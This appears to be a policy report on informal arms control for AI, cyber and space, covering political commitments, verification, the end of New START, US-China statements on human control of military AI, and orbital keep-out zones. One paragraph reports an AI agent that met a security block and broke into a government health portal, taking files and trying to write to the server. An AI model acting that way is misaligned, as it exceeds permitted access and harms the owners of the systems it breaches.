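# Informal Arms Control for AI, Cyber and Space: Political Commitments, Norms, Risk Reduction, Confidence-Building and Export Controls

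## Arms control with and without a treaty

Arms control is military cooperation or restraint between rivals that aims to make war less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for. The most widely used definition comes from the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). In the passage reprinted in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), they present arms control as an extension of military strategy. They argue that enemies share an interest in avoiding a war that neither intends, holding down the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the violence if war comes anyway. None of these aims requires fewer weapons. *The Future of Arms Control* makes a similar case using game theory, treating war and the preparation for it as not zero-sum, and leaves open whether the level of armament would fall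 at all.

Arms control does not end rivalry either. In *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies*, the nuclear policy analyst Anna Péczeli (2024) points out that great powers have often used it to lock in their own advantages. She treats newer military capabilities, including AI, cyber operations, space weapons and hypersonic missiles, as a nuclear problem, because an attack on a state's warning satellites or command computers could push that state towards using nuclear weapons. She wants guardrails around the most destabilising uses of these capabilities, rather than a halt to their development.

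Rivals that accept such guardrails still have to choose how to commit to them. For most of the past half century, the United States and Russia limited their largest nuclear forces by treaty. States can also use declarations, shared rules of conduct, exchanges of information or national licensing laws. Péczeli thinks AI and cyber capabilities are mostly unsuited to treaties, so arms control in these areas would depend largely on the other methods.

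### The legal line

An arms control commitment is formal if it binds states in international law and informal if it does not. Kartchner and Pitman (2002), on whom Péczeli draws, stress in *Alternative Approaches to Arms Control in a Changing World* that this depends on what the states intended, whether or not they wrote anything down. For instance, the European states, the United States and Canada produced a long and detailed document on military confidence-building at Stockholm in 1986, and stated in paragraph 101 that the measures were "politically binding". The signatories of the 1975 Helsinki Final Act, a broad East-West accord, specified that it was not a treaty for the purposes of the United Nations Charter.

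Legally binding commitments are distinct from political ones in principle, but the distinction is sometimes unclear in practice. In 1974 the International Court of Justice ruled that France's public statements about ending its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific could legally bind it, even though it had signed no agreement to end them.

In the United States, a "treaty" is an agreement that the president ratifies with the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, while an "executive agreement" is one the president concludes alone or with a majority in both houses of Congress. Under international law, however, any binding agreement between states is a treaty, whatever its title, and Kartchner and Pitman add that an executive agreement binds a president's successors. Péczeli therefore classifies executive agreements as formal arms control, and this report does the same.

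The 1972 Interim Agreement on strategic arms shows that the same limits can be either legally binding or informal. It was an executive agreement that President Nixon submitted to both houses of Congress, and it froze the number of American and Soviet strategic missile launchers for five years. When it expired in 1977, both governments announced that they would continue to observe the same ceilings, while making clear that no formal agreement was in effect.

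Formal measures do not have to set ceilings on weapons, either. The 1988 executive agreement between Washington and Moscow to notify each other of ballistic missile launches is binding, but it requires them only to share information. Péczeli describes a similar proposal by Linton Brooks, a former head of the US National Nuclear Security Administration. Under a binding treaty, the two countries would exchange plans for their missile defence interceptors, covering a period such as ten years. They would update the plans annually and change them only after long notice, perhaps three years, but neither would have to give up any interceptors.

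### Péczeli's five categories

Péczeli sorts informal measures into five categories. The examples in the table are hers, and most are proposals. NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications, meaning the people, sensors, computers and links that a state uses to decide on and order the use of nuclear weapons.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Political commitments | A state, alone or with others, declares that it will do or refrain from something, without legal force. | Nuclear powers promise not to launch cyber operations against each other's NC3. |
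| Norms and behavioural rules | States share expectations about how they ought to behave, and these extend to states that promised nothing. | A US declaration of February 2023 on military AI calls for human control over nuclear weapons decisions. |
| Risk reduction | States act, alone or together, to make accidents, misreadings and unwanted escalation less likely or less harmful. | A state adds safeguards and backups to its own NC3 against cyberattack. |
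| Confidence- and security-building measures | Rivals agree to exchange information, give notice or admit observers, so that each can see that an activity is not a threat. | Governments announce missile tests and space launches in advance. |
| Export controls | A state requires a licence for, or forbids, the transfer of listed goods, software or knowledge. | Supplier states restrict hardware designed to run machine learning in military systems. |

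She finds many overlaps among the five, and some appear in her own proposals. For example, she proposes that the United States, Russia and China agree to keep their satellites a minimum distance from each other's high-altitude satellites. She classifies this as a political commitment because the three governments would make a promise, but she grants that it is also partly behavioural arms control, which restricts what states do with a capability rather than which capabilities they own.

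### What a treaty adds

In Péczeli's account, formal agreements offer enforceability and verifiability, which informal ones lack. A legal framework gives states rules for sharing sensitive information and admitting inspectors, as well as a procedure for settling disputes. It also makes commitments harder to abandon. Informal measures are faster to negotiate, take effect without ratification, and are easier to adapt when technology changes unexpectedly. They also cost less, because they usually come without elaborate monitoring. But cheating is harder to detect, and a government that detects it may have to reveal its intelligence methods to prove it.

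Most of these contrasts, including the one over enforcement, are matters of degree. Kartchner and Pitman observe that international law has relatively few provisions for enforcing agreements, and that very few treaties contain specific remedies for violations. An injured state can withdraw, impose sanctions or rebuild the forces it gave up, and it can do much the same when a rival breaks a political commitment. Western governments frequently accused the Soviet Union of violating the human rights provisions of the Helsinki Final Act, even though the Act was not legally binding. A treaty does not create an authority to enforce it, but it gives the accuser a stronger case and often a standing commission in which to make it.

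Legal form has a similar effect on durability. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed either party to withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, and the United States did so in 2002. The treaty's legal form secured only six months' warning, which a state dropping an informal commitment does not have to give.

Speed is a more solid advantage of informal arms control. In 1991 Presidents George Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev announced parallel withdrawals of short-range nuclear weapons without negotiating a text. By contrast, START II, a 1993 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, never took effect. The Russian parliament did not approve it until 2000, and then only on condition that the United States ratify further agreements. However, US presidents have limited freedom to act without a treaty. Congress changed the law in 1993 so that a president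 may not reduce or limit American forces "in a militarily significant manner" except by treaty or with new legislation. That restriction applies to cuts in weapons, but it seems to leave more room for promises about conduct, which make up most proposals on AI and cyber operations.

Informal measures cost less than treaties because they lack inspections, and that lack also makes compliance harder to verify. If states add inspections to an informal measure, they will have to pay for them.

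The usual argument for flexibility is that AI changes too quickly for any fixed text. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, considers this obstacle real but often overstated. It argues that risk reduction depends on how fast armed forces can absorb AI into their training and routines, which they do slowly. If that is right, the case for informal agreements on AI has to rest less on the speed of the technology than on the difficulty of checking what anyone does with it.

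### Legal form and verification

Verification means gathering and judging evidence, through inspections, satellites or other means, on whether a state keeps its commitment. Péczeli lists it among the benefits of formal agreements. This is generally true, since few governments will let foreigners into a missile base without legal rules on what they may see. But the Biological Weapons Convention is a treaty without formal verification, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes, and the Vienna Document provides for military inspections among the states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe even though it has no legal force.

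Nuclear arms treaties have varied just as much. Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up agreements for years during the Cold War, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). The agreements that the United States and the Soviet Union reached in the early 1970s relied on "national technical means", meaning each country's own satellites, seismographs and intelligence services. New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010, allowed each country up to 18 inspections a year of the other's strategic nuclear sites, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). The treaty it replaced, in force since 2003, was equally binding but had fewer monitoring provisions than the 1991 START I agreement.

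A treaty can also remain in force after verification stops. Inspections under New START ended in 2020 with the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 and, as Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports, halted the required data exchanges. Both governments said they still observed the numerical limits. For its last three years, New START was legally binding but worked much like a pair of political promises, because each side had to rely on the other's word and its own intelligence services.

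Whether a measure is legally binding is therefore separate from whether anyone can check compliance with it. Calling an agreement "informal" means only that it is not legally binding.

### Why AI, cyber tools and satellites resist counting

Verification of nuclear treaties developed around physical objects. New START capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. These limits make sense because long-range missiles are large and expensive, and nobody can turn one missile into two by copying it. They also rest on physical measurements that trained experts can confirm independently, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) emphasises. This can take ingenuity when weapons look alike. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20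 but permitted the SS-25, which looked the same from outside but carried a different arrangement of warheads, a physical difference that instruments could in principle detect.

A trained AI model is a file that its owner can copy in minutes, store anywhere and run on thousands of computers, so a limit on the number of models would mean very little. States could instead restrict some property of the system, as the 1987 INF Treaty restricted missile range. The course text *How to control?* expects such qualitative limits to matter for new technologies because autonomous functions in a weapon are intangible and cannot be counted. But these limits are harder to verify for software. Inspectors can estimate a missile's range from its size and test flights, while whether a drone waits for a human order before it fires may depend on a few lines of code that its operator can change after an inspection.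 *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* finds that methods for working out what happens inside a neural network are still too immature to give evidence that experts would generally accept, so examining the model itself would not settle the question either.

Persi Paoli, Vignard and colleagues (2020), in *Modernizing Arms Control*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, thought controls on algorithms would be hard to enforce and suggested regulating AI chips, or the equipment that makes them, instead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and proposes that states gather their AI chips in declared facilities, where inspectors could confirm that the chips are present and monitor what they do. Chips, at least, can be counted, and a count would show how much computing power a state has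 for building and running large models. It would reveal much less about a modest targeting program that runs on ordinary military computers. Access would also still be a problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates physical inspection of military production sites as highly feasible within two to four years, but names political will and the loss of privacy as probable barriers.

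AI is also dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses. This alone does not rule out a treaty. Vaynman and Volpe point out in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology is dual-use to some degree, yet states have managed to regulate rockets and nuclear reactors. Software is harder to regulate because an outsider can hardly tell its civilian and military uses apart. A reactor that makes fuel for bombs leaves physical traces, but an image-recognition model that sorts photographs of crops may need only some further training to sort photographs of tanks. No government will accept a ban that also covers civilian uses such as sorting crop photographs.

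Cyber tools are hard to control by agreement because many of them rely on a software flaw that the target has not noticed. If two states agreed to declare their tools and let each other inspect them, each would learn about the flaws in its own systems and fix them, making the inspected tools useless, whereas a missile is just as threatening after inspection. A state that complied honestly would therefore lose its tools of this kind, while a state that hid some would gain an advantage.

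States can count one another's satellites by tracking them from the ground, but the count doesn't show which ones are weapons. Péczeli describes co-orbital weapons, satellites that could destroy another by colliding with it or by attacking from a distance with lasers, microwaves or an electromagnetic pulse. A spacecraft built to approach and repair a satellite needs much the same engines and sensors as one built to ram it, so only its movements might reveal its purpose. The proposal for keep-out zones therefore sets a distance. Péczeli takes the proposal from researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who suggest 700 kilometres. The rule needs no definition of a space weapon and, unlike with most rules for software, other governments could watch for a breach.

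These technologies are hard to count for reasons other than their novelty. Hypersonic glide vehicles are also new, but the old methods of arms control largely fit them because they are physical objects carried on missiles. A rocket lifts and releases the vehicle, which then glides towards its target at great speed on a path that is hard to predict. Péczeli considers these weapons dangerous because they shorten the time for decisions and leave the defender unsure what they are aimed at. New START already applied to gliders on intercontinental ballistic missiles, such as Russia's Avangard, although it left out weapons that follow a ballistic path for less than half of their flight. Péczeli suggests that a successor treaty could include ground-launched gliders of intercontinental range whatever payload they carry, or that a separate agreement could cap their number. Under such a rule, inspectors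 would not have to establish whether a given glider was nuclear or conventional.

### The end of New START

The difficulty of counting weapons does not seem to be the main obstacle to arms control treaties. Long-range nuclear missiles can be counted, yet New START, which limited them, expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. This left the American and Russian arsenals without a binding limit for the first time in more than fifty years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). Each country holds roughly 4,000 warheads.

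President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did the same. As in 1977, a lapsed agreement would have continued as a political commitment. President Donald Trump did not take up the offer. The United States argued that a treaty with Russia alone no longer made sense while China was building up its forces, and China, whose arsenal is far smaller, refused to join. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. It is unclear whether the deal existed or what its terms were, and the six months would have ended in August.

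On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and issued a short joint declaration, repeating that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promising a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), calls this useful but badly insufficient. He notes that the same three countries, with France and Britain, made a stronger statement in 2022, and that the five have held nuclear talks since 2010 without tangible results. The day after the summit Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, saw no grounds to expect negotiations soon, according to the Spanish broadcaster RTVE's *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026). Ryabkov also wanted any future framework to cover everything that affects strategic stability,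 including new military technologies, so negotiators would have to deal with the technologies that are hardest to count alongside missiles.

Washington and Moscow still carry out a range of risk-reduction measures from the Cold War, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026), and on the day New START expired they agreed to restore high-level contact between their armed forces. The paper also raises a far more ambitious possibility, that the United States, Russia and China might voluntarily observe the old ceiling of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. China could probably accept this limit, since it would be unlikely to exceed it even with every launcher loaded. But such an agreement could become unstable without a formal verification system, according to the paper.

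## Political commitments

Judging a political commitment, which has no legal force, requires knowing who makes it, what act it requires or rules out, who may rely on it, and what would count as a breach. Putin's offer to keep observing New START's limits was unusually clear on all of these points because it used the treaty's definitions, so a single warhead over the ceiling would have been a breach. Governments making promises about AI and cyber operations have no expired treaty whose definitions they can use, and they tend to be vague about what would count as a breach.

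Péczeli separates unilateral commitments from negotiated ones. A state can make and withdraw a unilateral commitment on its own, as with the American promise of 2022 not to carry out destructive anti-satellite missile tests. In a negotiated commitment, both governments agree on the wording beforehand, so each can later hold the other to it. Commitments can also be reciprocal, with one government announcing a step and a rival replying with a list of its own. These are quick to make because the governments don't have to negotiate a text, but the two lists may not match, and neither government has accepted the other's interpretation of them.

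### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives

The best-known reciprocal promises are the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991 and 1992, which dealt mainly with tactical nuclear weapons, short-range weapons meant for use on a battlefield or at sea. On 27 September 1991 President Bush announced that the United States would bring home and destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, including artillery shells. It would also stop carrying tactical nuclear weapons on surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft in "normal circumstances", which left it free to put them back in a crisis.

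Bush worried that Moscow might lose control of its arsenal as the Soviet Union broke up, and he acted without first negotiating an agreement. Koch's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-1992* reports that Soviet and allied leaders heard of the plan only hours before Bush announced it in a speech. The United States would carry out the plan whatever Moscow did, except for two proposals that depended on a Soviet response, one for talks and one for the agreement that became START II.

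Gorbachev replied eight days later. He promised to eliminate nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and tactical missile warheads, and to move naval tactical weapons into central storage. He also promised to remove the warheads from air defence missiles and destroy a "portion" of those warheads. In January 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, confirmed these promises and added figures. Russia would eliminate a third of its sea-based tactical weapons, half of its air defence warheads and half of its airborne tactical weapons. It would put the other half of the airborne weapons into storage if the United States did something similar.

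The American record is fairly clear. The Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* reports that the United States finished its withdrawals in 1992 and finished destroying weapons, including about 2,000 artillery shells and short-range missiles, in 2003. But it kept more weapons than the speech might have suggested. According to Sokov and Potter's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, civilian officials in the Pentagon insisted on keeping many warheads for sea-launched cruise missiles in storage, and only the nuclear review of 2010 led to their retirement. Storing them did not break the promise, which required the navy to take these weapons off its vessels but did not specify whether to destroy them.

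Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine promised in December 1991 to send all Soviet tactical weapons on their territory to Russia by July 1992, and all three did so. What Russia then did with its stockpile is much less certain. In 2007 a Russian general, Vladimir Verkhovtsev, put the cuts at 50 per cent in the air force, 60 per cent in the missile defence troops and 30 per cent on nuclear submarines, which is close to Yeltsin's figures. He gave no figure for cuts to the ground forces' weapons, which Gorbachev had promised to eliminate, and said only that Russia had committed itself to removing them completely.

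The percentages are also hard to use because outsiders never knew the starting number. Estimates of the Soviet tactical arsenal in 1991 ran from 12,000 weapons to nearly 21,700, so cutting it by half could have left anywhere from 6,000 to almost 11,000. In 2005 the US State Department complained that Russia had not publicly accounted for the destruction of its artillery shells, mines and air defence warheads. The department did not repeat the complaint in its 2017 compliance report, although Russia had published little in the meantime that would have answered it.

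Corin, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, calls the initiatives "reciprocal unilateral commitments", which are politically binding and cannot be verified. They still account for a large part of the fall in the American nuclear stockpile, which shrank by almost half between 1990 and the end of 1994, before the first START treaty took effect. They worked because each government wanted to be rid of most of the weapons involved anyway. They gave much less reassurance later. Russia declared in 2005 that all its tactical weapons were on its own territory, and in 2023 Putin announced that some would go to Belarus. Washington objected, but the initiatives had created no commission where it could raise the matter and no agreed text it could cite.

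### The 2015 promise on commercial cyber theft

On 25 September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced in Washington an agreed text under which neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The two governments had negotiated the promise, each could rely on it, and it ruled out a specific act.

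To show a breach, however, the accuser had to establish that a government had ordered or knowingly helped the intrusion, and that it meant to pass the stolen material to a company. The promise did not cover spying for national security. In the same year, the United States discovered that hackers, whom its officials linked to China, had taken the personal records of more than 20 million people from the government's personnel office. Such a theft would not have been a breach even after the summit. Stealing the plans for a jet engine with both civilian and military uses could be a breach or ordinary espionage, depending on who received them.

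The number of detected intrusions did fall. In *Red Line Drawn* (2016), the American security company FireEye examined 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. It found them active in about 60 compromised networks in early 2013 and in fewer than ten by May 2016. But the decline had begun by mid-2014, more than a year before the summit, so the promise cannot have started it.

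Several other things could explain the fall. In May 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five Chinese military officers for commercial hacking, and in the summer of 2015 American officials disclosed that they were preparing sanctions. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and fighting corruption in them, which probably made it riskier for military hackers to steal for private clients. Some of the work may also have passed from the army to the Ministry of State Security, whose contractors were harder to detect. If so, hacking fell by less than FireEye observed. CrowdStrike, another American security company, reported attempts to hack seven American technology and pharmaceutical companies within about three weeks of the summit, the first on the day after it.

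These explanations are compatible, and the counts are not enough to distinguish them. The effect of the promise is especially hard to separate from that of the threatened sanctions, because China made the promise partly to avoid them. The promise probably confirmed a change that Xi had his own reasons to make, and may have extended it.

The restraint did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official of the US National Security Agency, said that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement, although he accepted that intrusions had at first fallen sharply. A month later the Justice Department charged two men with a long hacking campaign against companies that manage other firms' computer networks, and alleged that they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. China denied it. Britain also accused China, citing similar promises that China had made to it and to the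 G20 in 2015. The promise was useful in a way that the nuclear initiatives never were, because several governments could cite the specific commitments they thought China had broken. Their evidence came from private security firms, intelligence services and criminal investigators, none of which the agreement had provided for.

### Human control of military AI

The United States and China have twice reached an understanding about keeping people in charge of military AI. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The text published by the White House closely matches the Chinese wording, which is repeated in CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026). Both versions add that the two countries should develop military AI in a prudent and responsible manner.

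The nuclear half of the Lima statement is narrow and fairly clear. A government that let a computer order a nuclear launch would be in breach. The commitment was also easy to accept, since neither government is known to have wanted such a computer. Péczeli thinks arms control gains are easiest where states have already decided to forgo something, and that such decisions are worth recording because this can stigmatise the practice for others. The statement does not prohibit using AI to sort data from warning satellites or to recommend a response to a president who has a few minutes to decide. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute considers the statement an important point of agreement, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, but observes that both countries show signs of building AI more deeply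 into their nuclear systems.

The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 appears to be much wider, but it is also much harder to pin down because none of the written statements released after the talks included it, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out. The public knows of it mainly from a television interview the next day with US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who used the administration's term "super intelligence", or SI, for AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) covers a press briefing on the same day at which Trump described the understanding differently, and Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) gives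 the Chinese version.

| Speaker | What humans or governments should do | What it applies to | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Maintain human control | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Affirmed by both, in matching texts |
| Bessent | Humans should "always be involved" | "any military decisions that SI makes" | Agreed, according to Bessent |
| Bessent | SI should not be "autonomous" | "major military actions" | Agreed, according to Bessent |
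| Bessent | No launch "without a human being involved" | Any "major military operation" | Agreed, according to Bessent |
| Trump | "joint guardrails" | Not specified | Still to be worked out |
| Xi | Ensure that AI "always remains under human control" | AI in general | What the two countries should do |

Bessent described a rule that the two countries had already agreed, while Trump described one they were "going to do". The Chinese account does not mention military decisions. It reports that Xi called for human control and for cooperation against AI safety risks, and it records no reply from Trump. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* interprets the Chinese account as a joint pledge of more cooperation on AI, but such a pledge is not a rule about military operations. DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?* reports that Xi had made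 his call in nearly the same words at the White House in September, so their use in November is not evidence of a new commitment.

An understanding can still have value when the two governments describe it differently. After Biden and Xi met in November 2023, the White House announced talks on the risks of advanced AI, while the Chinese statement only listed AI among several subjects for cooperation, as the Carnegie Endowment (2023) noted. The talks took place in Geneva the following May. However, it is much harder to verify whether a foreign army lets its software choose targets than whether two delegations have met.

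The American and Chinese verbs also differ. Control implies that a person can direct and stop the system, while involvement requires less. An officer who approves each target is involved, but so is one who approves 500 targets in a minute, or who switches on a drone that then searches for its own targets. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve every shot. The United States could therefore claim to honour Bessent's version without changing anything.

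An incident at sea suggests that human involvement alone may be a weak safeguard. According to CCTV News, which cites CNN, an American intelligence analyst used a chatbot that wrongly identified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material, and US forces began preparing to board. Just before they acted, an officer looked into the report and found that it had come partly from AI. People took part at every stage, so the boarding would have satisfied Bessent's rule had it gone ahead. The officer prevented it by checking the AI's work, a step that none of the formulas mentions. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

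"Major military action" is just as vague. A nuclear launch is major on any reading, and a single warning shot presumably is not. It is less clear whether the term covers a cyber operation that shuts down a port without hurting anyone, or a missile defence battery that fires by itself because no human could react in time. Small automatic responses can also add up to a battle that nobody decided to start. Bessent's last formula covers only the launch of an operation, so a commander could order an offensive in person and leave every later choice of target to software. His first has no such threshold and covers any military decision that SI makes, including trivial ones. As Udinmwen (2026) observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained what counts as a major action, how large a role humans must play or how anyone would monitor compliance.

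The Straits Times describes proposals that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published shortly before the September summit. Jiang urged the United States and China to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they could not use the same language to justify different degrees of autonomy. In Shenzhen, the two governments agreed on neither a definition nor common wording. For now, the understanding is best regarded as an American report of a shared principle, which would become a political commitment if Beijing confirmed it publicly.

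Both governments could probably accept a principle this loose because it does not restrict their competition. The understanding concerns what armed forces do with AI and does not limit how capable the systems become. Bessent said it had nothing to do with competition. In September, when the two countries also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

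### Company pledges

Private companies build most of the leading AI models and have begun to sign pledges alongside governments. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and neither the United States nor China signed.

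The Paris Call is not arms control in the sense used here, which requires military cooperation or restraint between rivals. France and Canada are allies, and the companies' rivalry is commercial. The shared alerts might make a dangerous accident less likely, but fire codes also reduce the risk of accidents without being arms control. It is also unclear who could complain of a breach, since a company that skips an outside test can say the test was not appropriate.

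Some company pledges come closer to arms control because they restrict what an army can obtain. In the Cybersecurity Tech Accord of 2018, more than 30 firms, including Microsoft and Facebook, promised not to help governments launch cyberattacks on innocent citizens and enterprises. Google promised the same year not to develop AI for weapons. A rival state might welcome such pledges, but it has promised nothing in return and has little reason to rely on them, since the company can change its mind or the army can hire another supplier. Google dropped its promise in February 2025 when it revised the AI principles on its website.

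Companies could matter more in carrying out commitments that states make. If the United States and China agreed to a limit on large AI models, the commitment would still be between the two governments, but the firms that train and run the models would have to implement it, much as chemical manufacturers have to declare certain products under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### A promise to leave nuclear command systems alone

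Péczeli proposes that nuclear powers promise not to launch any cyber operation against one another's nuclear forces or NC3, the command, control and communication systems behind them. She draws on Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who argues from historical cases that technological revolutions are more likely to lead to war when they create weaknesses that an opponent can exploit. NC3 now depends on computers for almost everything. If a government found an intruder there during a crisis, it might fear losing the ability to launch and decide to use its weapons while it still could. It might also stop trusting the information from its own systems and misjudge an attack, or believe it was under attack when it was not.

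Péczeli concedes that such a promise would be hard to verify. She would back it with deterrence, so that a state that broke it could expect a response in kind.

The main difficulty is that spying and preparing an attack both begin with finding a flaw, getting in, hiding and mapping the network. A program installed only to read messages may also be able to download new instructions that could let it delete or forge them a year later. Investigators can look for signs of intent in the code. Code that copies files to an outside server suggests espionage, while code that can alter commands or disable equipment suggests sabotage, especially on a machine that stores nothing worth stealing. But this analysis can take weeks, and a government in a nuclear crisis may have minutes. Even a correct finding that a program had only spied so far would not rule out its later use in an attack.

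A promise that banned attacks but allowed spying would therefore be nearly useless when it was needed, because a state that found an intrusion could not tell whether it was an attack or spying. Péczeli's wording avoids this problem by covering every kind of cyber operation, so that any intrusion is a breach. But states would have to give up intelligence that they value highly, including early signs that a rival is readying its missiles. Each would be tempted to keep a hidden foothold in case the other did, and would face no consequences if it went undetected.

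A victim can carry out a threat to respond in kind only if it knows who was responsible, and justifying the response in public may require it to reveal how it detected the intrusion. It would then have to break into the attacker's NC3, which is what the promise was meant to prevent, at a time when the attacker would be expecting it. In peacetime, the threat adds little if each government already assumes that the other is trying to get into its systems. The promise would probably need a milder penalty for peacetime intrusions, such as exposure or sanctions, and a separate understanding about crises.

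The two governments would also have to agree on what counts as part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Some satellites and communication links serve both nuclear and conventional forces, so a state might attack one to win a conventional battle without meaning to attack the nuclear system. A list of protected networks would reduce that risk but would help the rival find them. A general description would not give the rival that help, but a state could more easily attack a protected network by mistake.

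AI makes it harder still to judge the intent behind an intrusion. In June 2026, according to CCTV News, an OpenAI agent collecting Australian medical data ran into a security block and got into a government health portal on its own, where it obtained internal files and tried to write to the server. No state had ordered it to do so. If an agent did the same to a military network, the victim would see an intruder reading files and trying to change something, as it might in an attack.

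With this danger in mind, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, has proposed a narrower promise that only humans could authorise an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI to attack nuclear command systems autonomously, and would add protections for energy, finance and healthcare. Governments might find Sisson's rule easier to accept than Péczeli's because they could still spy and even attack deliberately, but for the same reason it protects NC3 less. It would reduce unintended attacks, but a victim who discovered an intrusion could not tell from the network whether a person had authorised it.

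### Keep-out zones in high orbit

Under the proposal for keep-out zones, American, Russian and Chinese satellites would stay 700 kilometres away from each other's high-altitude satellites, including those that detect missile launches. Of the proposed commitments, this is the one for which a breach is easiest to define. The zones would prevent some alarms over routine repositioning and give the defender time to respond if an approach were hostile.

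The time equals the distance divided by the closing speed. A satellite that crosses the boundary at 10 metres per second needs 70,000 seconds, or about 19 hours, to cover 700 kilometres. At 100 metres per second it needs 7,000 seconds, a little under two hours. These figures are rough because they assume a straight approach at constant speed, whereas real satellites follow curved paths and can accelerate.

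Without a zone, a rival's satellite may lawfully wait much closer. In 2015 a Russian satellite reportedly parked about 10 kilometres from a commercial communications satellite. An attacker at that distance would reach its target in about 17 minutes at 10 metres per second and in under two minutes at 100. The zone would extend the warning time from minutes to hours, enough for one government to ask the other what it was doing and perhaps to move the threatened satellite.

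The defender would lose part of that time before its trackers noticed the approach. Most of these satellites are some 36,000 kilometres up. If the trackers checked on a given object once every six hours, the defender would still have at least 13 hours' warning of the slow approach, but the fast one could begin and end between two checks. An attacker also may not need to reach its target. A laser or microwave weapon that worked from 100 kilometres away would cut the slow approach to under 17 hours and the fast one to an hour and 40 minutes.

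The zones would also be large for such a crowded region. Many high-altitude satellites sit in the geostationary ring above the equator, where they match the Earth's rotation. The ring is about 265,000 kilometres long and holds more than 500 working satellites, so even if they were evenly spaced, neighbours would be only about 500 kilometres apart. If a strict 700-kilometre rule applied to every satellite, many would breach it immediately. The three governments would have to exempt satellites already in place and allow for those drifting past to a new position, or protect only a short list of satellites. They would also have to give up close inspection of each other's satellites, which the American and Russian armed forces both practise.

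Tracking from the ground would show that a satellite was inside the boundary, but not why. Its engine might have failed, or its operator might have miscalculated. A government that disabled the satellite on that evidence could start a war over an accident.

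## Norms and rules of behaviour

If the United States, Russia and China agreed on keep-out zones around their high-altitude satellites, India could send a satellite into one without breaking any promise. But if the zones became a norm, other governments would consider it wrong for any state to enter them, and would criticise India even though it had never agreed to them.

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) reports that most scholars define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. In arms control the actors are states, and the standard applies to all of them, or at least to all those in a region or a class such as the nuclear powers.

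A norm, unlike a habit, involves a judgement about what states ought to do. Most countries launch satellites eastwards to gain speed from the Earth's rotation, but nobody condemns Israel for launching westwards over the Mediterranean. Norms have no legal force in themselves, but a norm can become binding customary international law if states follow it widely and do so because they believe the law requires it.

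### How norms spread

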